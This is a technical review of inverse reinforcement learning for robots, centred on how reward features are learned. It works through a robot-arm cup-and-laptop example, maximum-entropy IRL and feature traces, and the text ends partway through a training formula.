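# Learning feature functions for inverse reinforcement learning and their robustness to input data

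## Reward functions, features and inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from how they behave. The result is a reward function, which scores states or whole courses of action by how well they match the person's wishes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores highly under it. Ng and Russell (2000) gave IRL its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. IRL is mainly attractive for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify. For example, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes how researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward function to teach a remote-controlled helicopter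 advanced manoeuvres.

The pilot's preferences involved 24 features. A feature function takes a state of the world and returns one number that measures how strongly some property is present, such as closeness to an obstacle. Traditionally, engineers choose these functions by hand, which is hard for a robot that will work in people's homes because nobody can list beforehand everything its users might care about. One response is to let users teach the robot new features, as in Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL). Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues introduced this method for a robot arm in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021) and extended it in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022).

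### A cup, a laptop and a robot arm

Both FERL papers start with a robot arm carrying a cup across a table on a path that passes over a laptop. A spill would ruin the laptop, so the person would like the arm to go around it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) still opens with a version of this scene, in which a coffee cup passes too close to a laptop.

The raw state, written $s$, is the full list of numbers describing the scene at one moment. In the FERL experiments it consisted of 27 numbers for the positions of the robot's joints and the objects, plus the orientation of the robot's hand. A trajectory $\tau = (s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T)$ is the sequence of states from the start of a movement to its end. The person can tell the robot about the task by giving a demonstration, which is a complete example of the task, or a correction, which is a push or other intervention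 while the robot is moving.

None of the 27 numbers is "closeness to the laptop". A feature function has to compute that from them, and the one in the 2022 paper is

$$\phi_{\text{laptop}}(s) = \max\{0.3 - d(s),\, 0\},$$

where $d(s)$ is the horizontal distance in metres between the hand and the laptop. The value is 0.3 directly above the laptop, falls steadily as the hand moves away, and stays at zero beyond 30 centimetres. Height makes no difference, since a spill from higher up is no better. Bobu and colleagues describe this feature as a distance from the laptop, which can mislead, because the number goes up as the hand gets closer. Their feature for the cup works in a similar way: it is one minus the vertical component of the direction in which the hand points, so it is 0 when the cup is upright, 1 when the cup lies on its side and 2 when it is upside down.

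### Reward as a weighted sum

With $k$ features in hand, the usual next step is to give each one a weight and add them up. Writing $\phi(s)$ for the list of feature values in a state and $\theta$ for the list of weights, the reward for a state and the reward for a trajectory are

$$r_\theta(s) = -\theta^\top \phi(s), \qquad R_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} r_\theta(s) = -\theta^\top \Phi(\tau),$$

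where $\Phi(\tau)$ is the list of feature totals, each feature summed over the states of the trajectory. The minus sign makes features behave as costs. A positive weight on the laptop feature means that the person wants the arm to keep away from the laptop, a weight of zero means indifference, and a negative weight means that the person would like the arm to hover there.

Papers differ on the sign in front of the weighted features in the reward. Bobu and colleagues (2022) write it as a plus, but the true reward in their experiments gives closeness to the laptop a weight of +10, which, taken literally, would reward moving the cup over the laptop. Their rule for updating the weights also has the sign used for costs. Writing the reward with a minus makes the formulas consistent with one another and with the experiments. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), who build on FERL in *Environment Edits as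 a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, state explicitly that a higher feature value means a lower reward. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use the opposite convention in *Masked IRL*, with negative weights for things to avoid, so the signs of their weights need to be flipped before comparing them with FERL's.

A weighted sum of features is a crude model of human preference, but researchers keep using it because it leaves little to learn. Once the features are fixed, a few weights define the reward, and a handful of demonstrations may be enough to estimate them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the error bounds on estimated feature averages grow only with the logarithm of the number of features. The weights are also easy to interpret if the features share a scale. Otherwise, a weight of 10 on a feature that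 never exceeds 0.3 could matter less than a weight of 2 on a feature that reaches 5.

The features also limit which preferences the robot can represent. Suppose the robot has features for the tilt of the cup and the height of the hand, but none for the laptop. Two states with the same tilt and height, one above the laptop and one half a metre to the side, then get the same reward whatever the weights. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network on top of those two features wouldn't help, because the network would receive identical inputs for both states. Bobu and colleagues make this point more generally, describing a finite feature set as a truncation of the infinite family of functions needed to express every possible reward.

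The weighted sum also limits which preferences the reward can express. A person may want the arm to avoid the laptop only while it carries an open cup, a case that Ngui and colleagues test. Weighting "close to the laptop" and "cup is open" as separate features can't express this, because the penalty for closeness would be the same whether or not the cup was open. The robot would need another feature that is high only when both are true.

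### How people choose: the Boltzmann model

To get from behaviour to weights, the robot needs some assumption about how a person's preferences lead to the movements they demonstrate. Assuming perfection is a poor choice, because a single clumsy demonstration would then rule out the true reward. The standard alternative is the Boltzmann model, in which people pick trajectories with probability proportional to the exponential of reward:

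$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta R_\theta(\tau)}}{\int e^{\beta R_\theta(\tau')}\, d\tau'}.$$

The integral runs over all the trajectories the person could have chosen and makes the probabilities add up to one. $\beta$ sets how closely choice follows reward. At $\beta = 0$ every trajectory is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability concentrates on the one with the highest reward. Maximum-entropy IRL fixes $\beta$ at 1, so each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's odds by $e$, about 2.7.

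Real people depart from this model in systematic ways. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that people discount the future hyperbolically, while most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, and that people are often sensitive to risk, while the methods assume risk neutrality. They also review earlier experiments, which found that a wrong choice model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Discounting and risk probably matter less for short arm movements on a tabletop than for financial decisions, but people can still be clumsy or distracted.

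### Maximum-entropy IRL, step by step

The exponential in the Boltzmann model can look arbitrary. Ziebart and colleagues derived it from a weaker starting point.

The learner should behave so that its average feature totals equal $\tilde\Phi$, the feature totals averaged over the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain the reason for this target in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, equal feature totals mean equal reward, so the learner does as well as the demonstrator under the true reward without knowing its weights.

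Many different distributions over trajectories would hit the target. Among them, the method picks the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau) \log P(\tau)$, which is the most spread-out distribution that still matches the totals and so adds no preference that the data did not call for. Maximising entropy under the matching constraint, with one multiplier $\theta_i$ per feature, gives

$$\log P(\tau) = -\theta^\top \Phi(\tau) + \text{constant},$$

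and this is the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$. The multipliers that enforce the constraint are the reward weights.

It remains to find their values. The algorithm maximises the probability of the demonstrations by repeating the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\left(\tilde\Phi - \mathbb{E}_\theta[\Phi]\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\mathbb{E}_\theta[\Phi]$ stands for the feature totals that the current weights predict. If the demonstrations contain less closeness to the laptop than the current weights predict, the laptop entry of the bracket is negative and the laptop weight goes up. The updates stop when predicted and demonstrated totals agree. For a real arm nobody can enumerate the possible trajectories, so implementations estimate the prediction from a sample. Gleave and Toyer add that the derivation in this form suits deterministic settings, where an action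 has one certain outcome. With random outcomes it would favour actions whose results are uncertain, and a variant called maximum causal entropy corrects for that.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on over 100,000 miles of location data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. On trips held back from training, the most likely route under the learned weights shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest roads. The gain is modest, and the engineers could write down sensible features for this problem from a road map.

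### A worked example

In a simple example, the laptop sits between the start and the goal, and the arm can only go over it or around it. The detour feature measures how far the path bends away from a straight line. Going over the laptop gives a laptop total of 2 and a detour total of 0, while going around gives a laptop total of 0 and a detour total of 1. A person demonstrates the task ten times, going around nine times and over once by mistake, so the demonstrated averages are 0.2 for the laptop and 0.9 for the detour.

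With both weights at zero the two options are equally likely, and the predicted averages are 1 and 0.5. One update with $\alpha = 1$ gives

$$\theta = (0, 0) - \big[(0.2,\ 0.9) - (1,\ 0.5)\big] = (0.8,\ -0.4).$$

Going over now has a reward of $-1.6$ and going around has a reward of $+0.4$. This gap of 2 makes the probability of going around 88%, and a second update raises it to 89%. The probability settles at 90%, where the predicted averages equal the demonstrated ones. The weights are then about 0.88 on the laptop and $-0.44$ on the detour.

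By the method's own criterion the fit is perfect, yet the second weight is odd: it means that the person enjoys detours for their own sake. Nothing in the data requires this. To reproduce the 90%, the weights only have to satisfy

$$2\,\theta_{\text{laptop}} - \theta_{\text{detour}} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2,$$

and a whole line of weights does so. The table takes four points on that line and shows what each predicts if someone takes the laptop away.

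| Laptop weight | Detour weight | Reading | Goes around, laptop present | Goes around, laptop removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0 | Avoid the laptop | 90% | 50% |
| 0 | −2.20 | Prefer curved paths | 90% | 90% |
| 1.60 | 1.00 | Avoid the laptop, otherwise go straight | 90% | 27% |
| 0.88 | −0.44 | Some of both (where training from zero ends) | 90% | 61% |

### Why one demonstration fits many rewards

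If the robot also tracks the tilt of the cup, a third reading is possible. Suppose that going over the laptop happens to tip the cup, for a tilt total of 1, while going around keeps it level. Then a weight of 2.2 on tilt and zero on everything else also reproduces the demonstrations. The same movement can be explained by "avoid the laptop", "keep the cup upright" or "prefer curved paths", the readings that Bobu and colleagues give for a single demonstration in their laptop scene. A learner that chooses the wrong one has learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that fits the examples but is not what the person meant. Corrections are ambiguous too, because dragging the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, as Ngui and colleagues observe.

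Inverse reinforcement learning has had this problem from the start. Ziebart and colleagues noted that even a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal. The Boltzmann model rules out that case, because all-zero weights predict an even split and the person went around nine times in ten, but it still allows every pair of weights on the line. Even a thousand demonstrations from this scene, in the same proportions, would give the same equation. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) starts from the fact that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. According to Skalse and Abate, it also shows that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity. In the example, if the person goes around only 27% of the time once the laptop is gone, the detour weight must be about 1 and the laptop weight about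 1.6, which rules out the other rows of the table.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert without recovering the expert's reward. That guarantee applies to the task the expert demonstrated. Gleave and Toyer observe that many of the rewards consistent with a set of demonstrations lead to different behaviour, perhaps only in states that do not appear in the demonstrations. For example, a household robot reaches such a state when somebody moves the laptop.

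Inattention causes a different problem, because it can be mistaken for indifference. Merker and colleagues consider a person who concentrates on keeping the cup level and lets the distance from the laptop vary between demonstrations. They give each feature its own $\beta_i$ for how carefully the person attends to it, but $\beta_i$ and the weight $\theta_i$ appear in the resulting formula only as a product. If that product is near zero, the person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been busy with the cup, and it is impossible to tell which from the demonstrations alone.

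Having the right features makes inferring a reward from demonstrations easier, but not trivial. Hwang and colleagues used five features for a similar mug-carrying task and allowed each only three settings (approach, avoid or ignore), which still gives 242 different preferences. With no features, the robot has to choose among all functions of the raw state, and many more of them fit any given demonstration.

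The learned reward therefore depends heavily on where the features come from. An engineer can write them by hand but may leave out one that a user cares about. A neural network can learn a reward directly from raw states and demonstrations, forming its own features in the process. FERL instead learns each feature from feature traces, which are short movements that a person guides so that the feature falls from high to low, and it learns the weights afterwards. More recent methods use written instructions and language models. These methods require different kinds of human input, and researchers disagree about which kind the features should come from.

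## The case for learning features and rewards together from demonstrations

Demonstrations might be all a robot needs to learn a reward function. A person who carries a cup around a laptop shows that the laptop matters and how far out of their way they will go to avoid it, so a flexible enough model could learn the features and their weights together. The person doesn't have to name any features, or even know which ones they care about.

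Designers also miss features. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried repeatedly to hand-pick features for Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing its tip above a certain height. A controller trained on the resulting reward never reached that height in ten test runs, but a controller trained on a reward using features that an algorithm selected from demonstrations did. Hand-made features can also discard something useful. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that compressing raw data such as images into features loses information. A network trained on the raw data can keep whatever helps explain the demonstrations.

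### Combining simple features with logic

An early method still requires an engineer to supply features, but only simple ones. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduces FIRL, an algorithm that starts from a large collection of component features. These can be yes-or-no questions such as "is the hand within 10 centimetres of the laptop?" and "is the cup open?". FIRL joins components with "and", so it could build the combined feature needed for avoiding the laptop only while the cup is open.

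FIRL begins with no features and works in rounds. Each round, it finds reward values for the states that make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. It then fits a regression tree to those values, splitting the states by one component after another until the states in each branch have similar rewards. Each branch is a chain of "and" conditions that becomes a new feature for the next round. Arora and Doshi describe the tree as minimal, and according to *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the algorithm keeps a smaller tree if it fits nearly as well.

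Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. In one version, the expert drove fast except in the right-hand lane. On a new stretch of road, FIRL's average speed was 2.31, compared with 2.41 for the expert and about 1.06 for two methods limited to weighted sums of the given features. FIRL mispredicted 22.9% of the expert's actions, while those two methods mispredicted 27.0% and 38.6%, and random driving 42.7%. Levine and colleagues also tested a method that builds new features but has no good way of discarding irrelevant ones. When given a relevant speed feature, it matched the expert's average speed to three decimal places but sometimes drove fast in the right-hand lane, so matching the average did not mean it had learned the expert's rule.

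According to Bobu and colleagues, FIRL needs a discrete set of states, hand-made components and a reward that can be expressed with "and" conditions. A robot arm moves through continuous space, so the first restriction alone rules out FIRL for the cup and laptop example.

### Letting the data decide which features matter

FIRL also has trouble with human mistakes, because it looks for a reward that makes every demonstrated action optimal. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) found that FIRL learned an overly complex reward from imperfect demonstrations, one under which the mistakes were optimal. The paper introduced GPIRL, which uses the maximum-entropy model of choice to allow for mistakes and lets the reward be almost any smooth function of the features.

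It does this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel determines how closely the rewards of two states should agree:

$$k(s, s') = c\,\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i\,\big(\phi_i(s) - \phi_i(s')\big)^2\Big),$$

where $c$ sets the overall scale and $w_i$ sets how much feature $i$ counts. If $w_i$ is zero for the colour of the tablecloth, two states that differ only in the tablecloth must have the same reward. These weights measure relevance and have no sign. A large one for the laptop feature means that reward varies with closeness to the laptop, and the direction comes from the reward values themselves.

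GPIRL chooses reward values at a limited set of states, along with the weights, to maximise the sum of two terms. The first is the log-probability of the demonstrations under the reward. The second is the log-probability of the reward values and weights under the Gaussian process. This second term favours simple rewards that depend on few features. GPIRL interpolates the rewards of all other states from the chosen values.

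To test this, Levine and colleagues built "objectworld", a grid of 32 by 32 cells scattered with coloured objects. The true reward was positive within three cells of one colour and two cells of another, negative near the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. The other colours did not affect the reward. Given 16 or more eight-step demonstrations, GPIRL learned rewards that worked as well as the true one, including on new grids.

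On the highways used for training, GPIRL with yes-or-no features was only slightly better than the older methods, but on new highways it was much better. Levine and colleagues conclude that the older methods had learned a reasonable reward in terms of the wrong features, an error that did not show up on the training highways. GPIRL also did well with human demonstrations, which few of the later studies in this line used.

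"Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes" acknowledges that its tasks were chosen to be difficult for weighted sums of features. Given good features, ordinary maximum-entropy IRL would probably do about as well. GPIRL can also get stuck in poor solutions, so the experiments used random restarts. An engineer still has to supply every feature, since the method only determines which ones matter and how they combine.

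### Forming features inside a network

Wulfmeier and colleagues removed that dependence on the engineer, at least for grids. They replaced the weighted sum with a neural network $r_\theta(s)$ and showed that maximum-entropy training carries over almost unchanged:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_s \big(\mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mu(s)]\big)\,\frac{\partial r_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}.$$

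Here $\mu_D(s)$ is how often the demonstrations visit state $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mu(s)]$ is how often visits are expected under the current reward. With a single linear layer, this is the earlier update for feature weights. If the demonstrations pass over the laptop less often than expected, the bracketed term is negative for those states and the update lowers their reward. It also changes the reward of other states that the network processes in a similar way. This lets the network generalise, but the person may not consider those states similar.

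The flexibility helped most in a test called "binaryworld", where every cell of a grid is red or blue. A state is good if exactly four of the nine cells in its neighbourhood are blue and bad if exactly five are. One more blue cell can turn the best state into the worst, so GPIRL, which assumes a smooth reward, recovered the reward less accurately than the network. Logical conjunctions also work poorly. Wulfmeier and colleagues count 512 of them, one for each colour pattern. Only 252 of these patterns are good or bad, but that is still far too many to learn one at a time.

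On objectworld, the ranking depended on the amount of data. GPIRL learned a good reward from few demonstrations, and the network needed more to match it. The network needed still more when the researchers replaced the hand-made distance features with a map of which object was where. With filters covering three by three cells, it learned its own spatial features and performed almost as well as it had with the hand-made ones. The learned features could not have done better, because the researchers had defined the true reward in terms of the hand-made ones.

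Wulfmeier and colleagues expected their method's need for extra data to stop mattering once robots collect data autonomously. That seems optimistic for a robot arm in someone's home, where a person has to guide each demonstration. ME-IRL, the baseline in the FERL experiments, applies their method to such an arm.

### Choosing from a list of candidates

Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki reduce the amount of data needed by choosing features only from the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products. A state with $d$ variables has $d + d(d+1)/2$ of these candidates, so the 27 positions in the FERL experiments would give 405. If the learner matches the demonstrator's average for every candidate, its states have the same mean and covariance as the demonstrator's.

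These candidates only partly suit the laptop scene. They include every term of the squared horizontal distance between hand and laptop. But Bobu and colleagues' laptop feature is flat beyond 30 centimetres, and no quadratic function has that shape. A reward built from squared distance would keep increasing with distance to the far end of the table.

The researchers choose among the candidates using the maximum-entropy model, in which a trajectory's log-probability is a weighted sum of its feature totals plus a constant. A feature that belongs in the reward should therefore correlate with log-probability across trajectories. They estimate each trajectory's probability from how densely the demonstrations cover its states, score every candidate with a standard test of linear association, keep the best and learn their weights with maximum-entropy IRL. The method's weakness is that it treats how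 common a state is as a measure of how good it is, so a candidate that happens to correlate with how common trajectories are will score well whether or not the demonstrator cares about it.

The experiments tested this on three simulated control problems, using 100 or 200 demonstrations from trained software agents. The table gives the average score under the true reward, where higher is better.

| Features in the learned reward | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
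|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Hand-picked | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Automatically selected | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Benchmark: agent trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

Only automatic selection did well on all three. A follow-up, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), added products of three variables and tested the method on simulated walking robots. Its rewards had between 10 and 20 weights, while the networks used by the comparison methods, GAIL and AIRL, had 609. Both comparison methods are adversarial, meaning that they train a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's and use its output as the learner's reward. On a two-legged walker, the learner trained with the follow-up's reward scored 3,108, compared with 1,856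 for AIRL, 872 for GAIL and 4,242 for the expert.

A reward this small is also easy to edit. Doubling the forward-speed term for a running robot raised its average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09, but the ranges overlap because speeds varied widely within each setting. The researchers did not test the method with human demonstrations, and they acknowledge that it does not yet handle inputs such as images.

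### Too many explanations for too few demonstrations

The main objection to this approach is that a flexible model makes scarce demonstrations even more ambiguous. Bobu and colleagues argue that identifying the right reward takes varied demonstrations, and more of them when the raw state has more dimensions.

The approach's own experiments support this. CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, has only four state variables and so 14 candidate features. Even with 200 demonstrations, a reward that used all 14 scored 115, while one that used the selected subset scored 455. Baimukashev and colleagues suspect that noise or spurious correlations caused the lower score. The full set did fine on the other two problems, so the failure is not inevitable. But a deep network has far more freedom than a weighted sum of 14 terms, and few people would give a household robot 200 demonstrations.

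Spurious correlations also affect physical robots. In a *CUPID* (2025) experiment, a robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training data, each motion occurred more often with one background colour. The researchers identified and removed the demonstrations that were causing failures, mostly horizontal pulls in front of a white background. The robot then succeeded 84% of the time. It imitated actions directly, without a reward, but a reward network could learn to rely on the background in the same way.

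### Rewards that hold for every demonstrator

Regularisation, which penalises needless complexity, is the usual remedy for overfitting. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) proposes a more specific one, which is to keep each demonstrator's data separate and look for features that explain all the demonstrators equally well. Demonstrators who share a goal still differ in their habits, and pooling their demonstrations mixes the goal with the habits of whoever contributed most.

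For demonstrator $e$, with average feature totals $\tilde\Phi_e$, the penalty is

$$D_e = \big\lVert \tilde\Phi_e - \mathbb{E}_\theta[\Phi] \big\rVert^2 ,$$

and training adds it to the usual maximum-entropy objective with a strength $\lambda$. The penalty acts on the network that computes the features. Suppose one person gives 40 demonstrations with an average laptop total of 0.2 and a tilt total of 0.1, and another gives 10 with the same laptop total but a tilt total of 0.9. The pooled averages are 0.2 and 0.26. A model that matches them fits the pooled data perfectly and may well conclude that keeping the cup level is part of the task. Taken person by person, the laptop feature adds nothing to the penalty, while tilt adds $(0.1-0.26)^2 + (0.9-0.26)^2 \approx 0.44$. Training therefore pushes the network away from features like tilt. Features that are zero everywhere would avoid the penalty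 too, but they could not explain the demonstrations.

Ovinnikov and colleagues first tried the penalty on a grid where three groups of experts took different routes to the same corner. The groups were very unequal in size, though the paper gives the sizes as 40, 10 and 1 in one place and 400, 25 and 3 in another. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, using a neural network, overfitted to the demonstrated paths, while the penalty produced a reward that reflected the different routes. The researchers judged this by looking at maps of the learned rewards.

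In the second set of experiments, the researchers learned rewards for simulated walking robots from ten demonstrations each, then changed the physics and trained new controllers from scratch on the learned rewards. The table shows true scores after random changes to body mass, with AIRL as the underlying method. The middle column gives results for a common alternative penalty, which makes the reward change smoothly with its inputs.

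| Robot | AIRL alone | With smoothness penalty | With invariance penalty | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 | 3,168 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 | 3,565 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 | 3,120 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 | 4,341 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 | 4,774 |

AIRL alone failed completely on two robots, and adding either the invariance penalty or the smoothness penalty fixed both failures. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the two penalties' results are indistinguishable. The evidence for invariance in particular comes mostly from Humanoid, where the smoothness penalty made performance much worse. Ant and Walker2d provide some support, but their scores varied widely between runs. When Ovinnikov and colleagues replaced AIRL with GAIL or a version of maximum-entropy IRL, the invariance penalty raised scores on all five robots, though Ant still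 reached only 230 and 153.

The comparison probably overstates the penalty's benefit a little. The researchers tried four non-zero strengths for it and two for smoothness, and chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot. They name this tuning as the method's main limitation. The demonstrators were also less diverse than those assumed in the theory, since all the demonstrations for a robot came from a trained agent with random noise added to some of its actions. In the experiment, the penalty helped with noisy data from one source, which is an easier problem than separating a shared goal from several people's habits.

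The principle itself also has limits. It removes only what varies between demonstrators, so if everyone tips the cup when reaching over the laptop, tilt and closeness remain confounded. It can also discard something that matters if some demonstrators paid less attention to it than others. And it treats individual preferences as noise around a common goal, whereas a household robot is often supposed to learn one person's preferences. The principle fits better where people broadly agree on the goal. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies the principle to reward models for language models, where response length is a typical spurious feature.

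With only one demonstrator, the variety has to come from the situations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which environments to request demonstrations in, from a set where the same actions have different effects. The learner first cycles through all the environments to estimate the reward, then picks those that should reduce its remaining uncertainty most. They prove a bound on how many demonstrations are needed to learn a transferable reward, and the bound's rate does not depend on the number of environments. In their experiments, active choice considerably reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

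*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) narrows down the possible rewards by representing them as computer programs. A language model writes candidate programs, and an evolutionary search refines them against expert trajectories. The method learned accurate rewards for simulated robots, a grid world with language instructions and Android phone tasks. The demonstrations may still fit several programs, but a person can read the chosen one and see whether it refers to the laptop or only to the tilt of the cup.

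## The case for teaching each feature separately with feature traces

A person who demonstrates carrying a cup around a laptop teaches the robot both which properties of the scene matter and how much each one matters. Bobu and colleagues argue that demonstrations are so ambiguous because they combine the two, and they propose teaching them separately. The person first teaches the robot what closeness to the laptop is, using movements that concern only closeness. The robot then has only a few weights left to learn from demonstrations or corrections.

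Some newer work keeps this split but doesn't use traces. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) learns features from language corrections and weights from demonstrations, arguing that language better conveys meaning and demonstrations better convey preferences. Someone could therefore accept that features should be taught separately without accepting that traces are a good way to teach them.

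### What traces add to demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues give three reasons to expect more from traces. The first is that features are taught separately. A robot that already has a laptop feature can interpret a single detour as avoiding the laptop, with far fewer other explanations to rule out than a network that starts from raw positions. How much this helps depends on the robot's other features. If it also has a feature for detours, a whole line of weights can again explain the demonstration, as in the earlier worked example, and the robot can't tell avoiding laptops from enjoying detours.

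The second reason is that feature traces cover states that demonstrations avoid. Someone who wants to protect the laptop never demonstrates carrying a cup over it, so the robot sees no examples of the worst states and can only infer from their absence that they are bad. A trace for the laptop feature starts in those states. A good demonstration would also avoid states that are good in one respect but bad in another, such as a hand well clear of the laptop but right in front of someone's face. Traces can also pass through these states.

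Third, traces give information about individual states. Under the Boltzmann model, a demonstration gives information only about the trajectory's total reward, and a trajectory with a good total can still include poor states. Demonstrations in the FERL experiments had more than 60 states on average. In a trace, the person specifies the order of every state along the way.

Feature traces require the person to know which feature they want to teach, which demonstrations do not. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract for people to know how to teach, and that traces are a cumbersome way to teach sudden changes such as hard constraints. They also told participants in their user study which features to teach, so the study did not test whether people can identify and isolate a feature they care about only implicitly.

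### The trouble with asking for numbers

Bobu and colleagues teach each feature with traces, in which the person only has to keep the feature's value falling. The most direct method would be to ask the person to label many states with numbers, which would make feature learning an ordinary regression problem. They reject it because the robot would need a very large set of labels to learn anything useful, and because people are unreliable at putting precise numbers on their preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, likewise note that people often find it far easier to compare two options than to give calibrated scores.

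Whitfill and Slocum (2025) are less pessimistic about asking people for numbers. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, they asked five people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone, so the amounts contained real information. However, chatbot answers are very different from robot poses, and these people were judging the difference between two answers rather than scoring one in isolation.

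In a study closer to robotics, *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), participants taught a two-link arm to reach targets by setting a slider for each of a fixed list of states and movements. The display could show them the ideal reward for example movements, to train them to give better numbers. This training may reduce the noise in the labels, but not the number of labels needed. Labelling every state in ten traces of 31 states each would take 310 judgements, whereas a person can record the same traces by guiding the robot through ten movements.

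### Guiding the robot along a trace

Formally, a feature trace is a sequence of states $\xi = (s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n)$ along which the feature never rises:

$$\phi(s_i) \ge \phi(s_j) \quad \text{whenever } i < j.$$

By default, the method also assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest.

To teach the laptop feature, the person places the robot's hand directly above the middle of the laptop and moves it outwards until the distance seems safe. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. A trace for the tilt of the cup starts with the cup upside down and ends with it upright. For height above the table, the hand starts high up and comes down to the surface. Varied traces help more than repeated ones, and Bobu and colleagues remark that giving the same trace ten times is no different from giving it once.

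The point where the demonstrator stops is also informative, because it marks the edge of the region they care about. One feature in the experiments measures closeness to a human, and it extends three times as far in front of the human as to the side. To teach it, the demonstrator moved the hand farther when leaving from the front than when leaving to the side.

People can record a trace by guiding the real arm by hand, steering it remotely or dragging a simulated one. Starting every trace in the worst state is awkward with real equipment because it means holding a cup upside down or over a laptop. Ngui and colleagues avoid this by recording traces in extended reality, where a virtual robot can't damage anything. They also let people create a trace by moving an object while the robot's path stays fixed.

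### From movements to pairs and ties

The algorithm turns each trace into ordered pairs by matching every state with every later one. The earlier state in each pair should have the higher feature value. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the 2022 reward experiments, gives

$$\binom{31}{2} = \frac{31 \times 30}{2} = 465$$

ordered pairs, so ten traces give 4,650.

Bobu and colleagues count this multiplication as one of the method's strengths, but the 465 pairs are far from independent. If each state ranks above the next, those 30 comparisons imply the other 435. The additional pairs mainly help when the person's hand is unsteady. A small wobble can reverse two neighbouring states but leave states further apart in the right order, so most pairs remain correct.

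However, ordered pairs only compare states within the same trace. Suppose a network's values fall from 1 to 0.6 along one trace and from 0.4 to 0 along another. Every ordered pair is correct, but the network gives a higher value to the end of the first trace, where the person considered the hand safely clear of the laptop, than to the start of the second, where the hand was directly over it.

To rule this out, the algorithm treats the starts of all the traces as having equal feature values, and does the same for the ends. Ten traces give 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends, or 90 ties in total. These ties also help shape the feature. Tying starts at different heights above the laptop teaches the network that height is irrelevant there. Tying the ends for the feature that measures closeness to a human teaches the network that a large distance in front of the person is equivalent to a smaller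 one to the side.

Pukdee and colleagues provide some theoretical support for this step. They show that how efficiently scores can be learned from comparisons depends on how clear-cut the comparisons are and how well they connect the items. Without ties, ten traces would form ten separate groups, linked only by the network's tendency to treat similar states similarly.

### Training the network

The feature function is a small neural network $\phi_\psi$, where $\psi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. It has two layers of 64 units, which with 27 inputs comes to about 6,000 parameters, and a final step (a softplus function) that keeps the output positive. Training uses the network's outputs to predict which of two states has the higher feature value:

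$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\phi_\psi(s) - \phi_\psi(s'))}}.$$

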